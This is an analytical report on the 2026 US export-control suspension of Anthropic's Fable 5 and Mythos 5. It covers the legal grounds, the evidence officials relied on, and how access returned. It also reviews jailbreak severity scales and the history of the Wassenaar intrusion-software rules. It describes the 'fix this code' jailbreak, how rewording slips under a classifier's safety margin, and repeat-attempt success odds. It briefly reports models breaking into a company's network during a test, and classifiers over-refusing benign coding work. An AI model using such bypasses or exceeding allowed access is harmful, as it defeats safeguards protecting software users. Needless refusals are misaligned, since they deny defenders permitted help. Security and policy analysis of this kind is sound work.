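Lutnick also relied on section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of a 2018 export control law. The section lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls on emerging technology, for example "by informing a person that a license is required for export", which seems to be exactly what Lutnick did.

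But the provision applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) describes a slow process. The President has to lead it together with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. It has to draw on public and classified information and allow for public comment. The agencies also have to consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread. The security experts raised similar questions in their open letter when they pointed to Chinese models.

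Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had completed such a process. Their letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), cites the wrong paragraph, but their question is good. Commerce could answer that an earlier review had already covered models of this kind. It could also argue that section 744.22 is enough by itself, since it applies to any item the export rules already cover.

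### Why access inside the United States counted as an export

US export law has long treated some conversations and file transfers within the country as exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines the term to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Such a release, called a deemed export, counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, it has exported the code to Canada. The rule exists because people can take what they learn home with them. According to the bureau's guidance page *Deemed exports*, it doesn't apply to naturalised citizens and permanent residents.

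Applying this rule to Fable 5 takes a further step. A user who types a question gets an answer, and never sees the model's source code or its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling:

- The weights fit the law best. But they stay on the servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers.
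- Some answers might count as controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use items that the rules already cover, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers.
- Access to the running model is what the letter restricted, and here the legal basis is weakest.

Under three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. According to the Harvard essay, BIS also wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

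The government's best reply, set out in the same essay, is that enough access to a model might amount to a copy, because someone could put a huge number of questions to it and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. According to the essay, this would probably not persuade a court, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, raised the export question in a lawsuit it filed in Washington on 23 June.

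### Why everyone lost access

The letter did not formally restrict American users. But Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to The Next Web (2026).

Checking every account holder's passport wouldn't have solved the problem either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, points out that many people reach such models through other software. An American bank might build Fable 5 into a coding tool that an Indian contractor uses in Ohio. Anthropic sees the bank's requests but cannot tell which came from the contractor. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, Anthropic switched both models off for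 everyone.

Officials may have wanted this, since they had spent the afternoon asking for it. Their power over exports let them get it without an order addressed to American users. Using that power also locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, including, as Rozenshtein notes, some of the researchers the company might need to repair the fault. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted those employees for Mythos 5.

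### Who assessed the evidence

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He said there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Representative Pramila Jayapal questioned him about whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government.

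Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on an AI news site, describes CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in the decision. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and the office seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown but to have had little influence on the outcome. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. The article also cites Politico's list of the officials who weighed in, which names Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and three White House aides. Nobody on that list works for CAISI, and only Cairncross holds a post devoted to cybersecurity. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday,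 three days after the letter.

Transformer was arguing for a stronger CAISI, so it had a reason to stress that officials had ignored the office. But its account and Kessler's can both be true. In the testimony that S&P Global quotes, Kessler said which office assesses models, but did not claim that it had assessed Amazon's bypass. Earlier in the month, CAISI may have measured what the model could do, and senior officials may later have combined the results with Amazon's warning. If so, Kessler could fairly call the outcome an evaluation of risk.

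If this is what happened, the government could have decided without testing the new claim. Measuring the model's skill would show how much harm a complete failure of the safeguards could do, but not whether "fix this code" was such a failure. An old measurement also can't explain why officials changed their minds. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval. If officials already knew what the model could do and let Anthropic sell it on Tuesday, they must have learned or concluded something else by Friday. CAISI's results could be the new information only if they reached officials after the launch, and Transformer's "days before" is too vague to show whether they did.

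Another agency could have tested the bypass. Kessler told the committee that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models", which would cover the NSA as well as CAISI, but he named only CAISI.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse than it seems. Anthropic stated on the same Friday that other public models could find the flaws in Amazon's demonstration, so it had evidently compared the models in some way by then. A government tester with Amazon's code and prompts could have tried the same comparison that afternoon. The result would have been rough, but the tester would have had no commercial interest in it. Liccardo and his colleagues asked Lutnick which evaluations lay behind the decision, who had prepared them, and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

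### Did officials misread the evidence, or choose caution?

Some accounts from the administration's side describe a much bigger failure than the known experiment produced. Fox Business, drawing on what officials told it, reports that the workaround opened "the full cyber abilities" of Mythos, while Axios' sources spoke of access to "portions" of the model. Katie Moussouris's account of Amazon's report describes no access that broad. Any official who took repairs to known or planted flaws as proof of full access badly misread the evidence.

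Amodei put the opposing argument to officials himself, though. Amazon had treated the finding as urgent enough for its chief executive to call, while Anthropic thought it trivial but stood to lose its main product. Without a tester of their own, officials had to decide which company to trust, and one official told Fox Business that dealings with Anthropic that day had created a lack of trust.

Deliberate caution could also explain the decision, even if officials made no technical mistake. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's version of this explanation, in which officials who think a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two policies an official might be following. One restricts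 a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. The other restricts any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available, on the ground that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

The administration official who told Axios that only Mythos had crossed the danger threshold seems to have been thinking of the model's overall ability, which fits this explanation. Hoefer also notes that a rule based on capability is easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every rival model and tool can do. A government short of specialists will therefore tend to choose this broader rule.

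The government had let the release go ahead, and the order as written locked out foreign staff who could have helped with a repair. Both facts are evidence against a carefully reasoned decision of this kind, and the second looks more like haste.

The argument that a capability can't be recalled is also weaker for Fable 5 than for a model that people can download. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers it controls and can withdraw it within hours, as it did. Only the answers that users have already received can't be recalled. So the risk of waiting over a weekend to test the bypass was whatever attackers could extract in that time, which is little if Anthropic is right about the bypass and possibly a great deal if Sacks is.

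### Evidence that is not public

According to Nolan's summary, Semafor's report covered both access to Mythos by a China-linked group and the government's suspicion that the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. Nolan also wrote that Semafor could not establish how officials had formed the suspicion or what evidence they had.

Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a different story, from The Washington Post. Some weeks before the launch, Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to admit to Project Glasswing. It then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration believed had ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access, but officials were furious.

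Gizmodo treats this as the explanation for Semafor's report, but that may be wrong, because the telecommunications company got its access from Anthropic and didn't need a jailbreak. There could have been two separate concerns about China, or one story that changed as sources retold it. The Post's story also relies on anonymous sources, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper.

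Unlike the bypass, evidence of this type would explain why Lutnick based the letter on diversion to foreign intelligence services and why it included Mythos 5. But BIS may have chosen the diversion ground just because it was available and quick to use. By Anthropic's account, officials never mentioned any proof of Chinese access to the company. If they had such proof, their silence is odd unless they were protecting a source, because Anthropic was best placed to trace the access. Sacks's public account is based only on the jailbreak.

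The two unconfirmed claims about the NSA, one about Fable 5's guardrails and the other about the exercise on the agency's classified systems, are also relevant here. The public knows of them only second-hand, so they are weak evidence for judging the decision.

### Hostility after the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration for months. It refused a contract term that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic is fighting in court. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he started. Transformer attributes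 his removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls and wrote that every passing day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein, who quotes him, adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

Sacks denied any link between the order and the Pentagon dispute and wrote that the administration had issued the order reluctantly. Senior officials told Politico that it was a last resort. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that the controls rested on national security concerns. Denials from people involved in a decision are weak evidence about their motives, and Sacks had publicly attacked Anthropic many times before.

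Other facts fit less well with a campaign of punishment. A government looking for a pretext could have objected to Fable 5 before its release, when stopping it would have been simple. Politico's list of those who weighed in includes nobody from the Pentagon. Bessent, who told Amodei on the Friday that he was making a bad decision, later joined Wiles in pressing the Commerce Department to help restore access. Two weeks after the letter, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and never received an order, so the comparison isn't exact, but Anthropic was no longer the only company under pressure. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and has criticised its treatment of Anthropic, wrote that he couldn't tell whether this was a legal attack on the company or "extreme national-security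 hawkery".

The public facts best fit a cautious decision by officials who could not check the evidence and did not trust the company explaining it. Fear of a Mythos-class model explains why they cared, and Amazon's call explains the timing. Hostility toward the company probably mattered mainly because it made Anthropic's mostly sound technical argument easier to dismiss. This assessment would change with proof that a Chinese group had used the model, or with a government test from that Friday showing that the bypass reached further than Amazon's examples.

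### The objections in Congress

Members of Congress mostly criticised how the administration made the decision. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* reported scepticism and caution in the first week, and some members wanted more information before judging. At the July hearing Jayapal called the enforcement ad hoc, and Representative Gregory Meeks objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

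Senator Mark Warner and several colleagues took a similar position in a letter of 4 August, writing that the action of 12 June had raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect" (Senator Warner's office, 2026). They charged that an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives customers a reason to switch to Chinese models, which the US government cannot turn off by letter (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). But they also argued that the government could not be passive, citing as proof a July incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's network during a test.

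Kessler viewed the letter's value differently. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ..." if they ignore the voluntary testing arrangement the president set up on 2 June. A person familiar with the matter made much the same point more bluntly to Axios, calling the result "a de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not dare to cross the White House.

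The threat may well make developers more cooperative. But people close to Anthropic say the company had cooperated before the release and received the letter anyway. Another developer could conclude that cooperation offers little protection. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories might become less open with the government about their models, which would leave officials with even less evidence the next time a company calls.

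## How the Fable 5 controls were lifted, and how to score a jailbreak

While Fable 5 was offline, the news service AInauten reported, citing WIRED, that the White House wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks. The Decoder suggested that this might be impossible. Axios, in a passage that Willison quoted, described making the models impossible to jailbreak only as "one option". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, his reported terms included no such guarantee. Either officials had dropped the demand, or the press had overstated it.

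### Why no safeguard stops every jailbreak

One of the strongest arguments against such a demand came from Lutnick's own Commerce Department. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, the department's standards institute. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, he published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

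The newsletter's explanation, that people can phrase a request in infinitely many ways while a filter has only finitely many rules, is incomplete. A single rule, such as refusing every message that contains code, covers infinitely many phrasings, but it would also block every programmer. And no rule about wording can distinguish between two people who send the same message, such as a maintainer and a thief who both paste in the echo function and type "fix this code".

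Proving that a bypass exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tried to measure this difficulty by running 1,500 attacks against each of four models, using publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and puts the cost of finding one above $14,200, compared with about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. These figures apply only to this method of searching. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same attacks, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

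An official could reasonably require that a model withstand a specified amount of attack effort, and a tester could check whether it does. But nobody could confirm that a model meets a requirement that bypasses be impossible, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### The order in which access returned

Anthropic reportedly sent some of its most senior technical staff to the Commerce Department, including Logan Graham, who leads the team that attacks its own models, and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says they operate and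 defend critical infrastructure. In his letter, Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article.

So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, rather than only about what it could do, because the government could approve a list of American organisations but not every member of the public. It fits a fear of Chinese access and a fear of jailbreaks equally well, so it doesn't show which one led to the original order.

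Four days later Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks itself and deal with them, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious activity. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Neither account of his terms mentions a technical test that the model had to pass.

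Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services worldwide on 1 July, and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards. Some previous users of Mythos 5 did not regain access. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for further Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 even after withdrawing its legal order.

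### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8.

This is an odd remedy for the tasks Amazon tested, since Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can do all of them. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may find the same flaws with the older model. The classifier is useful only if the code contains a flaw that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot. The public evidence doesn't show whether the original technique would have worked on such code.

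The 99% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording. The figure is a block rate for single requests, so it doesn't measure how often determined users are stopped, since they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterward, which should catch some people who keep trying. The figure also covers only one technique, and a sufficiently different wording would count as a new one.

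Anthropic adds that researchers from CAISI, the government's testing office, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public knows of this verdict through Anthropic, which benefits from it. Some later accounts make the verdict sound more specific than it is. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this. Infosecurity Magazine mentions only the new safeguards.

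Leaving out the old safeguards matters because, if CAISI thought those in place on 12 June were already extraordinarily strong, the government's own specialists disagreed with the reason officials gave the press for the shutdown. CAISI could clear this up by publishing the date of each test, what its researchers tried and how often they succeeded.

### How a bypass can stay inside the safety margin

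Anthropic's defence of the old safeguards depends on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and that harmful requests score above 70. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the developer sets the blocking threshold at 50 instead of 70. For Fable 5, the developer sets it at 30, so the margin is 40 points wide and many harmless requests fall inside it.

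A request to review code for security flaws might score 40, so Fable 5 would refuse it. Rewording it as "fix this code" might lower the score to 20, and the request would go through. This is a real bypass, but it only gives the user something the developer considered probably harmless, so Anthropic calls it minor. If the same rewording took 20 points off a request for a chain of exploits that scored 90, the request would still score 70 and Fable 5 would refuse it. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June were minor.

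This argument's weak point is its assumption that the score reflects the danger. "Fix this code" is the same request whether the attached file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that no other model can find. To tell these cases apart, the classifier would have to judge the code or the model's answer. Anthropic's classifiers do check answers as well as requests, so they may be able to do this, but the company has not published results on hard code.

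Anthropic's categories, published after the controls ended, also make the single exploit demonstration harder to dismiss. The high-risk category has an exception for finding flaws that other models can also find, but none for developing exploits. Read literally, it includes code showing how to exploit a flaw even if every rival model can write that code. Anthropic could reply, often correctly, that a demonstration falls well short of a usable exploit. But the list has no separate entry for a proof of concept, so an official using it could reasonably have classed the June demonstration as high-risk.

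### How a small error rate reaches many defenders

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not give a rate. Even a low rate can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. The following numbers are invented.

| In one day | Requests | Share blocked | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers using the technique | 100 | 99% | 99 |
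| Everyone else | 999,900 | 1% | 9,999 |

The classifier correctly identifies 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless requests, yet about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If Anthropic cut false alarms by 90%, the classifier would still block about ten harmless requests for every attack.

The false alarms would also fall mostly on people doing security work, because their requests look most like attacks. Suppose 50,000 of the day's harmless requests involve security work, and these trigger 8,000 of the false alarms. People doing security work would then have 16% of their requests blocked, while everyone else would have about 0.2% blocked and might not notice.

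Whether this is justified depends on what the 99 blocked attackers would have gained over Opus 4.8. If they would have gained nothing, the false alarms served no purpose. But giving 9,999 weaker answers may be justified if one of those attackers would have found a flaw in software that millions of people use. We can't tell which is true from invented rates, and nobody outside Anthropic has the real ones.

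The public has only anecdotes. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding and about refusals of basic biology questions, which a different classifier handles. Resilient Cyber reports that its writer was switched to Opus 4.8 when he asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks while researching his article.

### Moussouris's objection to the settlement

Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed the Amazon report and opposed the controls, welcomed the return of the models but objected to the classifier that came with them. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day, so a classifier that interrupts this work helps attackers, who can use foreign or freely downloadable models. She also expects other American developers to tighten their safeguards to avoid a letter like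 the one Anthropic received. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and will be left with the weaker answers.

She compares this with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. As a result, browsers and web services shipped with weak ciphers, and attackers benefited. The comparison is good in that both policies weakened a product that defenders use. It is less good because encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that finds unknown flaws also gives attackers a means of attack.

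Her view of who loses out is well supported, but how much they lose depends on how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.8 at the blocked work. By her own account, other models find the same bugs that Amazon's researchers found, so for those bugs a defender who gets Opus 4.8 loses little beyond time. With harder bugs, the defender loses more, but giving everyone the stronger model is also more dangerous. She therefore needs evidence about hard bugs to support her claim that self-limiting models are more dangerous than models with no guardrails, and she doesn't provide any.

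Checking who the user is would ease this conflict more than adjusting the classifier. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals more capable models and classifiers that block less. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three tiers of access, with existing Glasswing members moving to the one called Specialized Access. The programme answers much of Moussouris's complaint for people who can show that they work in security, but it does less for a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library and needs to fix it quickly.

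### Four scores for one jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble in June on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners it began drafting a scale, loosely modelled on CVSS, the 0-to-10 system that the security industry uses for software vulnerabilities. The draft, which Anthropic published in July, rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

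- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and offensive tasks it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. It scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is public.

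The sum of the scores sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it if the sum seems to understate the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 immediately, whatever its other scores.

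*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into an input such as a web form, is CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding as it stood on 12 June and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak. The hypothetical jailbreak is a prompt on a public forum that makes Fable 5 find unknown flaws, write exploits for them and build malware, usually on the first attempt.

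| Criterion | "Fix this code" | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right | Highest |
| Breadth | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Uncertain: a simple prompt, then several further steps | High |
| Discoverability | Zero or maximum, depending on the reading | Maximum |
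| Likely level | CJS-0, unless the first score changes | CJS-4 |

The result for Amazon's finding depends mainly on the first row, and Anthropic supplied both the scale and the measurement. The score also depends on whether assessors rate only the outputs Amazon obtained or everything the technique could obtain. CAISI has already tested the old safeguards, so it is well placed to try them on harder code. If "fix this code" worked on that code, the first score would be well above zero and the other rows would start to affect the result.

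Amazon could settle the breadth score by listing the types of flaw in its test code. Its transcripts would also show how much of the patch-testing scripts the researchers wrote by hand, which affects the score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability is more a matter of judgement. Amazon had reported the technique privately, which points to zero, but Anthropic gives the maximum to anything so easy to find that it "might as well be public", and rewording a refused request is the first thing many users would try. A fair test would be to give several people the refused request and time how long they take to find the technique. Newspapers around the world have since printed the prompt, so its current discoverability is no longer in question.

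Even the invented jailbreak's score for capability gain could change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports a test in which models tried to write complete exploits for the Chrome browser. Mythos succeeded in 56 of 410 runs, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in 50. Anthropic ran the test and was calling for regulation at the time, but it also cited a September report by CAISI that put GLM-5.3 at a similar level. Running GLM-5.3 with its guardrails removed takes a lot of computing power, so not every attacker can do it yet. As such models become cheaper to run, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 will score lower on capability gain, even though it will let an attacker do just as much harm as before.

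That is sensible for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it could mislead a regulator who takes falling scores to mean falling risk. A second score, measured against the tools available on a fixed date, would avoid this problem.

### The scale since July

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, published the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar", though it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version.

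The Forum scores almost the same four criteria from 0 to 3 and groups them into severity and likelihood. Its descriptions of the top and bottom scores are more concrete than Anthropic's definitions. A jailbreak gets a 3 for capability gain if it makes the model perform like one without safeguards, and a 3 for scope if it works across at least two unrelated categories of attack. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but should be handled under a platform's ordinary policies. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

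Two criticisms of Anthropic's draft also apply to this version, because moving the scale to an industry forum spreads control among more companies but keeps it within the industry. Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies it rates, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes the same complaint about Anthropic in particular, though it agrees with the company that the June bypass was minor at most.

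Resilient Cyber's other criticism comes from the history of CVSS. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to patch first, until CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, replaced that rule with one that takes more account of circumstances. A CVSS score by itself doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems. In June, officials could have learned from a jailbreak score how serious the bypass was, but not whether a foreign intelligence service was using it, which was the legal ground of Lutnick's letter.

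### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic set out four commitments on 30 June, which go into more detail than Lutnick's reported terms:

1. Before the broad release of a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working beside them.
2. It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards so that the government can test them. It will also share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the president's June order set up.
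3. It will create teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, and that the company had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. The promise to let them test the safeguards is most relevant to what went wrong in June, when the officials who ordered the shutdown seem to have had no test of Amazon's bypass. If testers had tried rewording refused requests before the launch, officials could have compared Amazon's warning with those results within hours.

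The second commitment depends on what counts as a "significant" jailbreak. Anthropic would have considered Amazon's finding insignificant, so by its own reading it might not have had to report the finding. An agreed scale would help if the government and the company also agreed on the level at which a jailbreak must be reported. So far, Anthropic has used the scale only to set its own response. It promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

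The third commitment would give a short-staffed government more capacity to test, but some of that capacity would come from the company under test. Testers who use Anthropic's computers and advice can still reach independent conclusions, provided they choose the tests and can publish the results without the company's approval. The commitments don't address either condition.

None of the four carries a penalty. Bove says Anthropic still has a commercial reason to keep them, because it has filed to sell shares to the public and investors would worry that the government might switch off its models again. The government has not accepted a matching limit on when it may send another letter. In the same post, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, and that regulation would have to set such a limit.

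## The intrusion software controls of 2013 to 2022: a broad rule corrected by practitioners

BIS had tried once before to restrict hacking tools without restricting the defenders who use the same techniques. In 2013 the United States and its partners in an export-control group agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software". The first American draft rule, in 2015, would have required licences for much ordinary security work. BIS never put that draft into force, and the version that took effect in 2022 exempts most of this work.

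### Why governments wanted the controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among states (41 in 2015) on which weapons and dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, should need an export licence. Its members revise the lists of controlled items each December by consensus, and each state then writes the changes into its own law.

Britain and France proposed the 2013 additions to address a real problem. After the Arab revolutions of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had supplied them with surveillance and censorship technology, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015). The computer scientist Collin Anderson submitted these comments jointly with five organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In July 2015, while BIS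 was taking comments on its draft, leaked documents from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team revealed customers in countries including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

Readers could easily miss how broad the wording was. Export Law Blog wrote in December 2013 that the proposed text was "somewhat narrower" than first expected. Security researchers came to the opposite view after comparing the text with the tools and messages they used at work.

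### Three items under the 2013 definition

BIS reproduced the agreed definition in its draft rule, published in the US government's official journal as the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Software is intrusion software if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures. These include sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the machine, and address randomisation, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where things are in memory.
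2. It extracts data from a device, changes data on it, or alters the normal course of a program so that the program will run "externally provided instructions".

Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and software for tracking lost equipment are excluded.

The Wassenaar states controlled the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it. "Technology" in export law includes technical information, so a written explanation can need a licence. The states did not control intrusion software itself; otherwise, a traveller with an infected laptop might have needed an export licence.

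| | Commercial spyware kit | Penetration-testing tool | Bug report with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | Met: the spyware hides from antivirus software | Often met: a realistic test has to get past the same defences | Met if the exploit defeats a protection such as address randomisation |
| Second condition | Met: the spyware copies messages and records calls | Met: the tool makes the target run the tester's commands | Met: the exploit makes the program run a harmless command as proof |
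| What needs a licence | The software that builds, delivers and steers the spyware | The software that builds, delivers and steers the test code | The unpublished explanation of how to develop the exploit |

The definition treats the spyware kit and the penetration-testing tool alike because it depends on what the software does, not on whether the target's owner has agreed. Anderson and his co-signatories said the American draft might affect CANVAS, Metasploit and CORE Impact, which companies use to audit their own networks.

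The bug report shows how the wording could hinder disclosure. The five-byte test for the echo function would probably have fallen outside the controls, since it extracts data but does nothing to avoid detection or defeat a countermeasure. To prove a more serious flaw, such as one that lets an attacker take over a modern program, a researcher may have to explain how to get around address randomisation, and that explanation is technology for developing intrusion software. So the more serious the flaw and the more thorough the report, the more likely the researcher was to need a licence before sending it to a vendor abroad.

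The controls did not cover published information. On a strict reading, an American researcher could therefore have posted a full explanation of a flaw online without a licence, but would have needed one to send it privately to the foreign company that could fix the flaw.

### What BIS proposed in 2015

The draft BIS published on 20 May 2015 would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS planned to refuse licences by default for any item that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the vendor has not yet fixed. Applicants would have had to hand over the relevant source code if BIS asked.

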